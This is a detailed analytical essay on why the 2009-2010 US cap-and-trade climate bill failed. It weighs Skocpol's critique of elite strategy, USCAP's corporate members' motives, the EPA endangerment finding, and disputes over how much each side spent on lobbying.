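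She infers HCAN's influence from this pattern of events rather than measuring it. When she and Lawrence Jacobs interviewed people involved in the health care law, especially in the Senate, they all dismissed HCAN's efforts. She thinks they missed the pressure their House colleagues felt. That is plausible, but Nancy Pelosi was also pressing those members, and nobody can say how many would have deserted her without HCAN.

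The climate campaign had nothing like this in its last months. Carl Pope, formerly of the Sierra Club, said of Clean Energy Works, "CEW was designed for a sprint. Instead of a sprint, we had a marathon."

1Sky might have supplied the missing grassroots pressure. Its partners included youth, labor and religious groups, as well as regional environmental groups that had worked with their legislators for decades. But the Sea Change Foundation and other large funders declined to fund it, apart from one $200,000 grant from the Energy Foundation. 1Sky's co-founder Betsy Taylor told Bartosiewicz and Miley that a funder said to her in early 2009, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference."

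But more money for 1Sky would not necessarily have helped the bill. Its target for 2020 was far stricter than anything in Congress, and in 2010 it opposed Kerry and Lieberman's bill because of the limits on EPA. "That was our line in the sand," Taylor said. HCAN had kept working for the health care bill after losing its favorite provision. Many local environmentalists disliked the climate compromise too much to do the same, so an organizer with a larger budget would still have had to change their minds. A reader in one important state told Skocpol, after seeing her draft, that those who knew about the bill tended to think it fell too far short to be worth rallying for.

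### What the bill offered voters

The bill was hard to explain to the public. Michael Parr, DuPont's lobbyist, told Bartosiewicz and Miley, "Hell, I barely understood the bill, and I basically wrote it." Waxman and Markey had won votes for it by giving allowances to utilities, refiners and steelmakers. These deals gave companies reasons to support the bill, but volunteers going door to door could hardly win people over with provisions like the refiners' 2 percent of the allowances.

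The bill included financial help, but most of the early relief would have come through gas and electricity companies, and households might never have noticed it.

This is why Skocpol favors cap-and-dividend. A family that received a yearly check would know how the law benefited it, and would have a reason to object if Congress tried to end the checks. Political scientists call this a feedback loop. Her main example is Social Security, which made older Americans more secure and more active in politics, and which they have defended ever since. She also imagines makers of efficient appliances advertising when the checks arrived, and environmental groups asking their supporters to donate part of the money.

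In a Grist reply to her critics two months after the report appeared, Skocpol (2013) proposed returning 75 to 80 percent of the revenue this way. She described a supporter of carbon pricing who said at a Harvard event that it would "only" raise electricity bills by $25 a month. She wrote that most families would find that far too much unless they could see that they were getting more back.

Bartosiewicz and Miley report that in one poll from 2009 or 2010, about three-quarters of Americans favored a cap with dividends, including 71 percent of Republicans. By Skocpol's own reasoning this proves little, because she warns against treating answers to pollsters as political support. Opponents also had not yet spent money attacking the idea.

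The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned both reports, also had an interest in the question. It spent about $1 million encouraging around a dozen state groups to work on cap-and-dividend from January 2009. Skocpol discloses this, says the fund left the report's contents to her, and calls the fund's effort too small and too late to matter. She does not claim that Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins's version could have passed in 2010.

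Canada later tried something similar. In 2019 the federal government began charging for the carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and it returned about 90 percent of the money, mostly as payments to households. Conservatives still campaigned against the charge as a tax, and in 2025 a new Liberal prime minister ended it for consumers. Six years of payments had not won the policy enough loyal voters. The Canadian case suggests that payments protect a policy less than Skocpol hoped, though it does not refute her, because she expected a dividend to help a movement that already existed.

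### The replies

Joe Romm, Eric Pooley and Bill McKibben all published responses to Skocpol, and David Roberts of Grist wrote three. McKibben had already said much the same as Skocpol about strategy, telling Bartosiewicz and Miley that the environmental movement had made "a decision to work at the elite level but not the popular level." He called the decision defensible and said it might have worked.

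Romm, the most hostile critic, dismissed the report as an opinion piece that had not gone through academic review. He insisted that the Senate had 51 votes for a climate bill and that Obama could have made Congress use reconciliation. Skocpol called this a "fantasy" and pointed to the April 2009 vote in which more than two dozen Democrats opposed using reconciliation for cap-and-trade. She overstated the force of that vote, which was not binding, but it is still much better evidence of what those Democrats wanted than Romm offered for his 51 votes.

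Pooley, by then a vice president at EDF, argued that a good plan can fail because of poor execution. Skocpol replied that USCAP's plan itself was bad and that the group had not just made a few mistakes late in the campaign. Some of the evidence favors Pooley, because the environmental groups could have started their Senate campaign before the House voted without changing the rest of their strategy. But nobody could have built a network like HCAN's in the few months before a Senate vote, so to have one, the groups would have had to choose a different plan by 2008.

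House and Senate aides raised a more serious objection. They told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they doubted any amount of public support would have been enough, though they agreed that politicians avoid hard votes until someone forces them to act. Bartosiewicz and Miley also acknowledge that a groundswell might not have saved the bill.

### Which votes organizers could have moved

The comparison with health care is weak because health care reform had political advantages that cap-and-trade lacked. Democrats had 60 Senate votes for health care in December 2009, and after losing one they could still finish the law through reconciliation. HCAN mostly had to keep Democrats from giving up on a goal their party had held for decades. People without insurance lived in every state, whereas the costs of a carbon cap would have fallen most heavily on particular regions.

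HCAN had much less success with senators who disagreed with it. Max Baucus never accepted the public option, and no Republican senator voted for the final law. The climate campaign had already won the House, where HCAN was strongest. In the Senate, it needed these kinds of votes, from Republicans and from Democrats who disliked the policy.

Some senators were still better prospects than others.

| Senators | What organizers could have used | What stood in the way |
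|---|---|---|
| Stabenow and Levin (Michigan), Sherrod Brown (Ohio), Specter (Pennsylvania) | Strong unions and many Democratic activists | Fear of losing factory jobs |
| McCaskill (Missouri), Webb (Virginia) | Obama's recent campaign volunteers | Coal power and many conservative voters |
| Bayh, Landrieu, Lincoln, Ben Nelson, Pryor, Rockefeller | Very little | Coal, oil, farming or industry at home; all six voted to cancel EPA's finding on greenhouse gases |
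| Snowe and Collins (Maine) | A state that Obama won easily | Pressure from their party |
| Scott Brown (Massachusetts) | A Democratic state and an election in 2012 | The conservatives who had helped elect him |
| Graham, McCain and other Republicans | Very little | Republican primary voters |

An HCAN for the climate could have done the most good in the first two rows. Union members in Michigan could have told Debbie Stabenow which protections for manufacturers would satisfy them, and then defended her for voting yes. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas shows the limits of pressure from the left. Unions spent heavily to defeat her in the 2010 Democratic primary, though not over the climate. She won the runoff on 8 June and two days later voted to cancel EPA's finding.

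Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican, would soon face voters much more liberal than he was. Skocpol notes that his score from the League of Conservation Voters was zero in 2010 and rose only slightly in 2011, when his next election was closer. Even in a state with many sympathetic voters, then, a Republican moved very little.

If organizers had held every Democrat and independent outside the third row and won over Snowe, Collins and Scott Brown, the bill would have had 56 votes. The sponsors would still have needed four more, and environmentalists had almost no power over most of the senators left to persuade.

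If the bill had needed only a simple majority, the sponsors could have done without the third row and any Republicans. Local organizing might therefore have achieved most by changing Democrats' minds about reconciliation, but it would have had to do so very early. Congress used its spring 2009 budget to choose which bills could use the procedure. The Alliance was only beginning its field campaign that March, and Clean Energy Works did not yet exist. HCAN had started a year before. A climate network of the same age could have spent the winter trying to persuade the 26 Democrats who voted against reconciliation in April.

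The campaign would have been difficult. Skocpol writes that many of these Democrats liked the 60-vote rule because it spared them a decision on a subject that divided their voters. The campaign would also have needed a different bill. A fee or auction with dividends suits reconciliation better than Waxman-Markey's many regulations did, so Skocpol's preferred policy had a procedural advantage that she did not claim.

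### The 2022 law

Skocpol guessed that the next chance for a climate law might come in 2017. It came in 2021, when Democrats again controlled Congress and the White House. By then, a youth movement of the kind Chris Miller had looked for had emerged. In November 2018, activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied Pelosi's office to demand a "Green New Deal," and climate policy became far more prominent in the next Democratic presidential primary.

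Democrats had only 50 senators, so they needed the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Protesters in kayaks paddled up to his houseboat in 2021, and that December he rejected the party's large spending bill. In July 2022 he agreed to a smaller one, the Inflation Reduction Act, after private talks with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The act passed through reconciliation with no Republican votes.

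Skocpol was right that no Republican would help, and the movement probably did a lot to make climate a top priority for Democrats. But protest does not seem to have won the vote of Manchin, a coal-state senator. Democrats had already decided to act, which made an insider bargain with him possible. He got new oil and gas leasing on federal land and in federal waters, and the law used subsidies instead of a cap.

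In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to cut back much of the law. Many of the factories it subsidized were in Republican districts, and some Republicans in Congress had asked their leaders to keep the tax credits, but nearly all of those members voted for the bill that cut the credits. The health care law had survived a repeal attempt in July 2017, when protesters filled town halls and the repeal bill failed in the Senate by one vote. Collins, McCain and Lisa Murkowski were the Republicans who voted no. Millions of people stood to lose their insurance, which gave them the kind of loyalty to the law that Skocpol wanted a dividend to create. That loyalty had limits, since the 2025 law also made deep cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

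## Whether business support was real

USCAP had companies to press Congress, while health care reformers had unions and community groups. Skocpol writes that the coalition's supporters "simply assumed" business leaders could bring Republican votes.

Few Republican senators supported a cap. In 2010 four Republicans represented the home states of Duke Energy (North Carolina), ConocoPhillips (Texas) and FPL Group (Florida) in the Senate, and none of them endorsed one. Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee told USCAP's chief executives, "You all should be ashamed of yourselves," in an exchange that Bartosiewicz and Miley take from Pooley's book.

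The House vote offers a little more evidence that the strategy worked. The eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey included Mike Castle of Delaware, home of DuPont, and three members from New Jersey, home of NRG Energy. But both states already belonged to the northeastern cap on power plant emissions, so these members may have needed little persuading.

Business leaders may have lacked influence over Republicans by 2009, or they may have had it and not tried very hard to use it. How hard they tried depended on why they had joined the partnership.

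### What the companies wanted

A company could join USCAP because it expected to profit from a carbon price, wanted better terms if a law was coming anyway, or feared other rules more.

Suppose a cap would cost a utility $200 million if it were written without the utility, and $80 million if the utility helped negotiate it. The utility should join the talks, since that would save it $120 million if a law passed. But if it would face no regulation without a law, it would still prefer no law, so it would gain by both negotiating and paying a trade association to fight the bill.

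Now suppose that, without a law, EPA would impose rules costing the utility $120 million. The negotiated cap would cost it only $80 million, so the utility has a reason to want it passed. If the utility is unsure whether EPA will act, it should support the cap only if it thinks the chance is above two-thirds, because at two-thirds the expected cost of EPA's rules is also $80 million.

| Motive | What the company wants | What it does when the law looks unlikely |
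|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | The law | Keeps lobbying for it |
| A seat at the table | Good terms if there is a law | Gives up the seat |
| Fear of EPA or state rules | Relief from those rules | Looks for relief without a cap |

Most members probably had more than one motive. DuPont made fourteen of the products in each General Electric wind turbine. Rio Tinto had invested in carbon storage, which the Blueprint would have subsidized. Jigar Shah, founder of the solar company SunEdison, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the companies wanted "a huge amount of wealth being transferred" to them in exchange for their support. Shah's industry had not been invited into the coalition, but the long fight over free allowances fits his description.

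Membership also helped a company's reputation. On the day ConocoPhillips joined in April 2007, Trillium Asset Management withdrew a shareholder resolution that would have pressed the company to invest more in low-carbon technology. Asked three years later whether ConocoPhillips had met expectations, a Trillium vice president answered, "No, quite the opposite," according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010).

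### The threat from EPA

On 2 April 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Court told EPA to decide on scientific grounds whether emissions from new vehicles endanger public health or welfare. If they do, the act requires EPA to set standards. The Bush administration did not decide. Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding, which concluded that they do, on 7 December 2009, the day the Copenhagen talks began.

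Several requirements followed from it:

1. EPA had to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, which it did in April 2010.
2. Once those limits took effect, anyone building or substantially expanding a large plant would need a permit that covered greenhouse gases. The plant would have to use the "best available control technology," which officials choose case by case.
3. EPA would come under pressure to set standards for whole industries, including existing power plants.

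The act counts a plant as large if it emits 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Those thresholds make sense for soot or sulfur, but a big apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide from its boilers. EPA estimated that the number of sources needing operating permits would jump from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. In May 2010 it announced that it would start only with those emitting at least 75,000 tons a year, and opponents sued, arguing that an agency could not rewrite thresholds that Congress had set. (The Supreme Court largely agreed in 2014, though it let EPA cover greenhouse gases at plants that needed permits for other pollutants.)

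Large utilities probably worried less about the permits than about not knowing what officials would demand. EPA had no free allowances to give away, and nobody knew whether it could allow trading or offsets. A new administration could rewrite EPA's rules. States were also adopting their own limits, and Jim Mulva, the chief executive of ConocoPhillips, said in 2007 that he did not want "50 different states coming up with their own program." Waxman-Markey would have replaced many of these rules, at least for a time.

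Fear of EPA cannot fully explain why USCAP began, because the coalition launched ten weeks before the Court ruled. But the Court had heard the case the previous November, so the founders knew such a ruling was possible. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that the companies became especially eager for a law after the ruling. They wanted one while Bush was still president. Peter Darbee of PG&E warned that waiting until after 2008 might bring "solutions less sensitive to the needs of business."

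But Congress could also protect companies from EPA without a cap, by taking away the agency's authority. Lisa Murkowski's resolution to cancel the endangerment finding, which the Senate rejected by 47 votes to 53 on 10 June 2010, would have done this for greenhouse gases. She used a procedure for overturning agency rules that senators cannot filibuster, so four more votes would have passed it there. It would still have needed to pass the House, and the White House had threatened a veto. Even so, a utility executive could see that nearly half the Senate wanted to remove the threat of EPA rules and ask for nothing in return. The administration had also postponed EPA's rules for power plants and factories until 2011. In the example above, each of these events lowers the chance of costly EPA rules toward the two-thirds at which the utility stops wanting a law.

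EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026, and the dispute is now in the federal appeals court in Washington. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal and follows the case closely, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that opponents first sued on 18 February and that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions. In July, about twenty states, several large cities and groups including EDF asked the court to pause the case so that EPA would redo part of its analysis, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). By mid-August the court had still not scheduled briefs on the main legal questions, as Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained.

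The repeal remains in effect unless the court blocks or overturns it. On 14 September EPA also repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to remove the remaining greenhouse gas limits on them (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). States, cities and health groups have challenged that repeal too. The companies were right in 2007 that EPA's rules could change with the administration, but the fate of the 2022 climate law suggests that an act of Congress might not have lasted either.

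### Bargaining with one hand

Skocpol argues that the negotiations inside USCAP were "inherently asymmetrical." A company could bargain for favorable terms in the coalition while its trade associations fought the resulting bill. The environmental groups had no similar option, because if they signed a compromise and then campaigned for something stronger, the companies could walk out and the agreement would collapse. The groups also needed a law more than the companies did, and in her view a side in that position will keep giving ground.

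Many USCAP companies belonged to associations that opposed the bill, including the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell were members of the petroleum institute when it organized the "Energy Citizens" rallies. Duke belonged to the coal lobby whose contractors sent forged letters to Congress. Ted Glick of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network told Bartosiewicz and Miley that industry would be content whether Congress defeated the bill or passed a "completely watered down" version.

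USCAP bound its environmental members less tightly than Skocpol suggests, at least before 2009. They publicly opposed the 2007 bill that Duke praised. In 2008 USCAP persuaded two House Democrats, John Dingell and Rick Boucher, to draft a cap, and its environmental members then objected that the draft's 6 percent cut in emissions by 2020 was too small. The National Wildlife Federation left USCAP but still supported the final bill. Even the Blueprint allowed its signers to argue for any cut between 14 and 20 percent by 2020.

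Her point about need is harder to answer. About half of EDF's program spending from 2008 to 2010 went to climate work, and its strategic plan named a federal cap as the top climate priority. If the talks failed, EDF would lose years of work while Duke could go on selling electricity, so a threat by EDF to walk away would have been hard to believe.

HCAN avoided this problem because all its members wanted a health care law and had committed themselves to the same demands. USCAP brought in opponents, so some conflict of loyalty was unavoidable. It could have asked companies to leave hostile associations, or at least to oppose them in public, but some companies would probably have refused to join. The asymmetry helps explain why the bill gave so much away, but not why it lacked votes in the Senate. If the environmental groups had bargained harder, the senators who thought the bill too costly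 would have liked it even less.

### Caterpillar, ConocoPhillips and BP

Caterpillar withdrew its support for Waxman-Markey on the day the House voted, citing provisions that affected manufacturers. ConocoPhillips also publicly opposed the bill because it wanted more free allowances for refiners. Both companies then stayed in USCAP for almost eight months, while its other members tried to get a similar bill through the Senate.

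ConocoPhillips, Caterpillar and BP left USCAP on 16 February 2010. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it still had "a strong commitment to a federal legislative solution" but that Congress had treated refiners and drivers unfairly. The complaint had some basis. The refiners' 2 percent of the allowances would have covered only about half the emissions from refining, according to Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP*. Refiners would also have needed allowances for the much larger emissions from the fuel they sold. They could have raised gasoline prices to recover that cost, but Red Cavaney of ConocoPhillips, who had run the American Petroleum Institute until the previous year, told the House energy committee that his company doubted it could recover all of it.

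BP's objection concerned natural gas, which it produced in large quantities. A strict carbon price should lead utilities to burn more gas and less coal. In AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010), a BP spokesman said that because of the concessions to coal, demand for gas might not grow for 10 to 15 years. The number of allowances was fixed, so giving more to coal-burning utilities left Waxman fewer for refiners. These concessions won votes in the House but drove away some of the companies whose support was supposed to help pass the bill in the Senate.

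In November 2009 the oil companies suggested to their USCAP partners that fuel buyers pay a fee linked to the price of carbon. The coalition, which could act only by consensus, apparently never accepted this. The senators negotiating with Lindsey Graham later adopted a similar idea, so oil companies could still get what they wanted outside USCAP. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010) reported that both companies said they expected to be more effective on their own.

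The timing still looks bad for the companies that left USCAP. They quit exactly four weeks after Scott Brown's election made a climate law much less likely, when a company that had joined to influence the law's terms would be expected to leave. Greenpeace had urged BP and Shell to quit the American Petroleum Institute over its rallies. BP quit USCAP instead, and Shell stayed in both.

Shell, Dow and others stayed in USCAP, so the National Center for Public Policy Research's *President Obama’s Cap-and-Trade Policy Takes Another Hit* (2010) oversimplified when it took the departures as proof that the coalition was a front for General Electric and the utilities. USCAP pointed out that three new companies had joined in the past year. But Roll Call's *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010) noted that the coalition was already lobbying less visibly, just when the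 Senate sponsors most needed help.

### The split in the Chamber of Commerce

Other companies publicly broke with the opposition. In August 2009, an official of the US Chamber of Commerce called for the EPA to hold a trial-like hearing on climate science and compared it to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution. Within six weeks, five well-known companies had left the Chamber or its board.

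| Company | What it did, September–October 2009 | USCAP member? |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Left the Chamber | Yes |
| PNM Resources | Left the Chamber | Yes |
| Exelon | Left the Chamber | Yes |
| Nike | Left the board but remained a member | No |
| Apple | Left the Chamber | No |

Duke also left the National Association of Manufacturers. In September it left the coal lobby, saying that influential members would not support a climate law in 2009 or 2010. Leaving is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, because these companies gave up allies they needed on taxes, labor and other issues.

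Most of USCAP's corporate members stayed in the US Chamber of Commerce. General Electric, for example, said only that the Chamber did not speak for it on climate. The departures of other companies embarrassed the Chamber but did not persuade it to support the House bill.

### What the lobbying records show

US law requires lobbyists to report which bills they work on. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, matched these reports with the fuels each electric utility used. Of 1,655 utilities, about 81 lobbied individually on Waxman-Markey and about 50 on Barbara Boxer's Senate bill.

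Kim and colleagues found that utilities that generated more power from renewable sources or natural gas were more likely to lobby on their own. Burning more coal made little difference once other fuels were taken into account. They conclude that companies expecting to gain sought particular provisions for themselves, while coal users worked through trade associations to stop the bill. Skocpol describes roughly the same division of labor, except that in her account the same company does both.

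The lobbying reports list the bill but not the side the lobbyist took. A gas-burning utility that lobbied on Waxman-Markey may have wanted it to pass, or may only have wanted more allowances in case it did. Lobbying for a special provision helps the bill only if the company also urges legislators to vote for the bill.

Companies outside the energy business were a larger obstacle than USCAP's strategy allowed for. In *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) collected public positions that American companies had taken for and against climate action, and found that most of the corporate opposition came from outside the highest-emitting industries. The companies usually expected to object are fossil fuel producers, other large emitters such as cement makers, and heavy users of electricity such as aluminum smelters. Cory and colleagues argue that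 opposition spreads through supply chains, since a carbon price also hurts companies that buy from large emitters or sell to them.

Caterpillar's factories, for example, were not among the country's largest polluters, but the company sold machines to coal mines. A coalition could therefore satisfy the biggest utilities and still face most of the business opposition.

More recent evidence supports profit as a motive on both sides. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, find that US-listed companies that lobby against climate policy have more carbon-intensive businesses, while those that lobby for it do more green innovation. This is compatible with Cory and colleagues' result, because companies outside the dirtiest industries can make up most of the opponents even if each one is less likely to lobby.

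Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, reaches the harshest conclusion. From a case study of the 2009–2010 fight, he finds that industry worked mainly to preserve the status quo and joined the cap-and-trade coalition to shape a law that might be inevitable. His account fits ConocoPhillips well, but it fits less well for companies that expected to profit from a carbon price, since they had no reason to prefer the status quo.

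### The utilities that wanted the bill

Exelon had the clearest reason to want a law. It ran the country's largest fleet of nuclear plants, which need no allowances. When a gas-burning plant sets the market price of electricity, a carbon price raises what every generator earns. At EPA's forecast of $16 an allowance, a gas plant emitting half a ton per megawatt-hour would add $8 per megawatt-hour to the price. Exelon generated about 154 million megawatt-hours a year, so it might have earned up to $1.2 billion more a year. The gain would have been smaller if Exelon had already sold some of that electricity at fixed prices or generated some of it from fossil fuels.

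Exelon's chief executive, John Rowe, publicly urged Congress in May 2009 to pass a climate bill that year despite the recession. Self-interest does not make this support false. A company that will earn more under a law is a more reliable ally than one that hopes to limit its losses, and Exelon remained an ally after the bill died. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) rated the 25 largest investor-owned utilities and found only four that broadly supported strong climate policy, including Exelon and PG&E but not Duke. According to YubaNet's summary of the study, trade associations generally scored lower than the utilities they represented, so companies could still leave opposition to those groups.

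Duke is harder to judge. It burned a lot of coal, and Jim Rogers wanted free allowances above all. But it reported spending more than $1.3 million lobbying on climate and related issues in 2009, and it left two associations that opposed the bill.

Matthew Nisbet, a communications professor who studied the campaign, counted the lobbying budgets of USCAP's companies as part of the bill's support. Critics replied that a company like BP had surely spent little of its lobbying budget on the bill. If so, Nisbet asked in Pacific Standard's *Placing the Blame for Death of Cap-and-Trade*, "how can we depend on them in the future?" The question is fair to ask about BP, but less so about Exelon.

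The most committed companies were also based in states where they had little chance of winning new votes. Exelon had its headquarters in Illinois, PG&E and Apple in California, PNM in New Mexico and Nike in Oregon. All eight senators from those states were Democrats, and none was among the party's holdouts. Duke in North Carolina and Entergy in Louisiana, which also lobbied for the House bill, had a better chance. Of their four senators, only Kay Hagan of North Carolina voted in June 2010 to keep EPA's finding. Richard Burr, David Vitter and the Democrat Mary Landrieu voted to cancel it.

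## Which side spent more

Many environmentalists blamed the defeat on their opponents' money. Matthew Nisbet, the professor who had counted the lobbying budgets of USCAP's companies as support, disputed this in *Climate Shift* in April 2011. He estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while the conservative groups and industry associations opposed to cap-and-trade spent $259 million. He wrote that the effort to pass the bill "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history."

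Within days, Joe Romm reworked the same data in Grist with help from Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, and concluded that opponents had outspent environmentalists by eight to one on lobbying. Mooney (2011) reported in *The Nisbet Report on Our Climate Failures, Part I* that Brulle had been one of Nisbet's reviewers but had withdrawn.

### What Nisbet counted

Nisbet made two comparisons. The first, which produced the $394 million and $259 million figures, used tax returns and annual reports to estimate what each organization spent on climate and energy programs. It left out companies' own spending. Some environmental groups reported a figure for climate work, but for most other organizations Nisbet had to assume what share of the budget went to it.

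| Organization | Share he assumed | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American Petroleum Institute | 50% | $96.7 million |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 25% | $52.7 million |
| Coal industry's lobby | 100% | $47.4 million |
| Nature Conservancy | 10% | $38.7 million |
| World Wildlife Fund | 10% | $22.4 million |

The totals are sensitive to these guesses. If the petroleum institute had devoted 75 percent of its spending to climate and energy, and the Chamber 50 percent, the opponents' total would have been about $360 million. Thomas Webler, a social scientist who wrote to Romm, checked Nisbet's estimate for the World Wildlife Fund against a tax return. After subtracting spending on field conservation and wildlife markets, he found only about $20 million for public education on all subjects, less than Nisbet had assigned to climate alone. Nisbet's total for environmental groups also includes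 about $10 million from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which opposed the bill.

Nisbet's second comparison covered lobbying. Companies do not have to report how much they spend on each bill, so he added up entire lobbying budgets for 2009. Environmental groups spent $12.8 million, USCAP's companies $152.7 million, and other supporters, such as Walmart and Bank of America, $64.1 million. Together they spent about $229 million, compared with $272 million for prominent opponents.

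Some critics confused the two comparisons. David Roberts first wrote in Grist that the $394 million included the companies' whole lobbying budgets, then corrected himself. Even by Nisbet's count, opponents spent more on lobbying.

### Three ways to count the lobbying

Romm and Brulle objected above all to counting every dollar that USCAP's companies spent on lobbying as support for the bill. The members included PepsiCo, Johnson & Johnson and Chrysler, which went through bankruptcy that year and had more urgent things to lobby for. Romm doubted that BP or General Electric had spent even a small fraction of its budget seriously pushing for a climate law. Brulle pointed out that, not counting the companies and other allies, opponents had outspent environmentalists $272 million to $12.8 million, or 21 to one.

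That ratio is also misleading, because it counts companies' budgets on only one side. More than half of the $272 million came from the US Chamber of Commerce, whose figure included advertising and much work against health care reform. Leaving out the Chamber cuts the ratio to ten to one. Oil companies also lobbied on taxes and other subjects.

Romm conceded that $272 million was probably too high. He preferred a comparison by the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics. The center put spending by the oil and gas industry at $175 million and by environmental groups at $22.4 million, a ratio of nearly eight to one. But the industry's total covers spending on all subjects, and about $44 million of it came from BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Nisbet had counted that same $44 million as support for the bill.

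A better rule would count only lobbying on climate. The closest anyone has come is a later study, *The climate lobby* (Brulle 2018), which covers 2000 to 2016. Brulle searched lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming," "cap and trade" and "fuel economy," and found 64,162 that contained at least one. He then multiplied each industry's lobbying spending by the share of its reports that contained such terms. If an industry spent $200 million and 40 percent of its reports mentioned climate, he would count $80 million. This method treats a report that mentions climate among ten subjects the same as one about climate alone.

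Measured this way, spending on climate lobbying totaled more than $2 billion over the whole period, in 2016 dollars. Annual spending stayed below $50 million through 2006, then rose to $362 million in 2009, more than 9 percent of all federal lobbying spending that year. Spending fell sharply after the bill failed. Business associations and the fossil fuel, utility and transportation industries together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

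Brulle did not divide the money into support and opposition, and he warned against doing so by industry. The larger side of his ten-to-one ratio includes both Exelon, which wanted the bill, and coal companies that fought it. But applying his 9 percent to Nisbet's list gives a rough estimate of what companies and their allies on both sides spent on climate lobbying. The table also shows the result at 50 percent, since energy companies probably devoted a far larger share of their lobbying than average to climate. Every row counts all of the environmental groups' $12.8 million.

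| Lobbying counted, 2009 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by companies and allies on both sides | $229 million | $272 million |
| None by the bill's corporate supporters and other allies; all by opponents | $12.8 million | $272 million |
| 9 percent on both sides | $32 million | $25 million |
| 50 percent on both sides | $121 million | $136 million |

If the same percentage applies to both sides, the totals are fairly close. Supporters spent more if that percentage is below about 23, and opponents spent more if it is higher. The real percentages surely differed, since a coal company had more reason than PepsiCo to lobby on climate. The larger disagreement is over whether USCAP's companies were lobbying for the bill at all.

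Nisbet replied in Pacific Standard that he had meant to show the resources each side had available, not what it spent on the bill. *Climate Shift* does contain this warning about the lobbying totals. But his university announced the report under the title *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), which many readers would take literally. His measure is also a poor guide to strength if companies would not use their influence for their side. ConocoPhillips, for example, had the second-largest lobbying budget in USCAP but publicly opposed the House bill.

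### The foundations' money

Nisbet showed more convincingly that the environmental groups had rich and well-organized donors. In 2006 several large foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, hired a consulting firm to study how philanthropy could do most to limit climate change. The firm's 2007 report, *Design to Win*, made cap-and-trade its top recommendation and urged American donors to raise their climate giving from $210 million a year to more than $600 million. The sponsors created a new foundation, ClimateWorks, to carry out the plan, and in 2009 Hewlett committed $461 million to it over five years. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber 2020) reports that the environmental groups had agreed on the strategy by early 2009.

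Nisbet examined 1,248 grants made from 2008 to 2010 by nine foundations linked to this plan. The grants totaled at least $368 million, and about half of the money went to 25 organizations, 14 of them prominent supporters of cap-and-trade. NRDC received $14.1 million, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection $10 million and EDF $7.5 million. Grants worth $39 million specifically mentioned cap-and-trade, and others for general climate policy probably paid for more of the same work.

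He compared the $368 million with the $31.3 million that foundations tied to the Koch brothers gave from 2005 to 2009 to conservative groups that disputed climate science. The comparison understates the Kochs' resources, because their company also spent $12.5 million on lobbying in 2009 alone. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the environmental groups lost for lack of money.

The foundations' priorities may have mattered more than the size of their grants. The 50-page *Design to Win* gave only two sentences to communication, the media and public opinion. Among the grants Nisbet studied, those involving policy or economic analysis totaled $48.9 million, while those involving job creation or worker training totaled $8.6 million. Funders with these priorities were unlikely to build the local network that Skocpol thought the campaign needed.

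### Money that charities could not use

Tax law also limited how environmental groups could spend their money. Most were charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, a large charity can usually spend no more than $1 million a year on direct lobbying and $250,000 on asking the public to press legislators about a bill. It cannot support or oppose candidates. Companies and trade associations have no such limits on lobbying.

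Charities can set up sister organizations that lobby without limit, but donations to them are not tax-deductible. EDF's sister organization spent $11.7 million on climate in 2009. Of the $394 million Nisbet attributed to supporters, 19 percent, or about $75 million, belonged to groups that could lobby without limit. For opponents, the share was about 85 percent of $259 million, or $220 million. Romm used these figures to argue that opponents had about three times as much of the money that mattered.

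The other $319 million still had some value, because a charity could pay experts to help design a bill and could advertise in favor of limiting emissions, as long as it did not ask viewers to support a particular bill. The rules help explain why supporters' advertisements could be so vague, and why EDF and NRDC wanted corporate allies who could lobby as much as they liked.

Opponents also spent more on advertising. By Nisbet's count, five opposing organizations spent $167 million in 2009, compared with $47.7 million for Gore's group, EDF, NRDC and the Sierra Club. Without the Chamber, which also advertised against health care reform, opponents spent $96 million, still twice as much. To raise more money from its members, the coal lobby cited Gore's $300 million pledge. It spent $31 million on advertising in 2009, nearly as much as Gore's group, so the pledge may have offset most of the help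 that Gore's advertising gave the bill.

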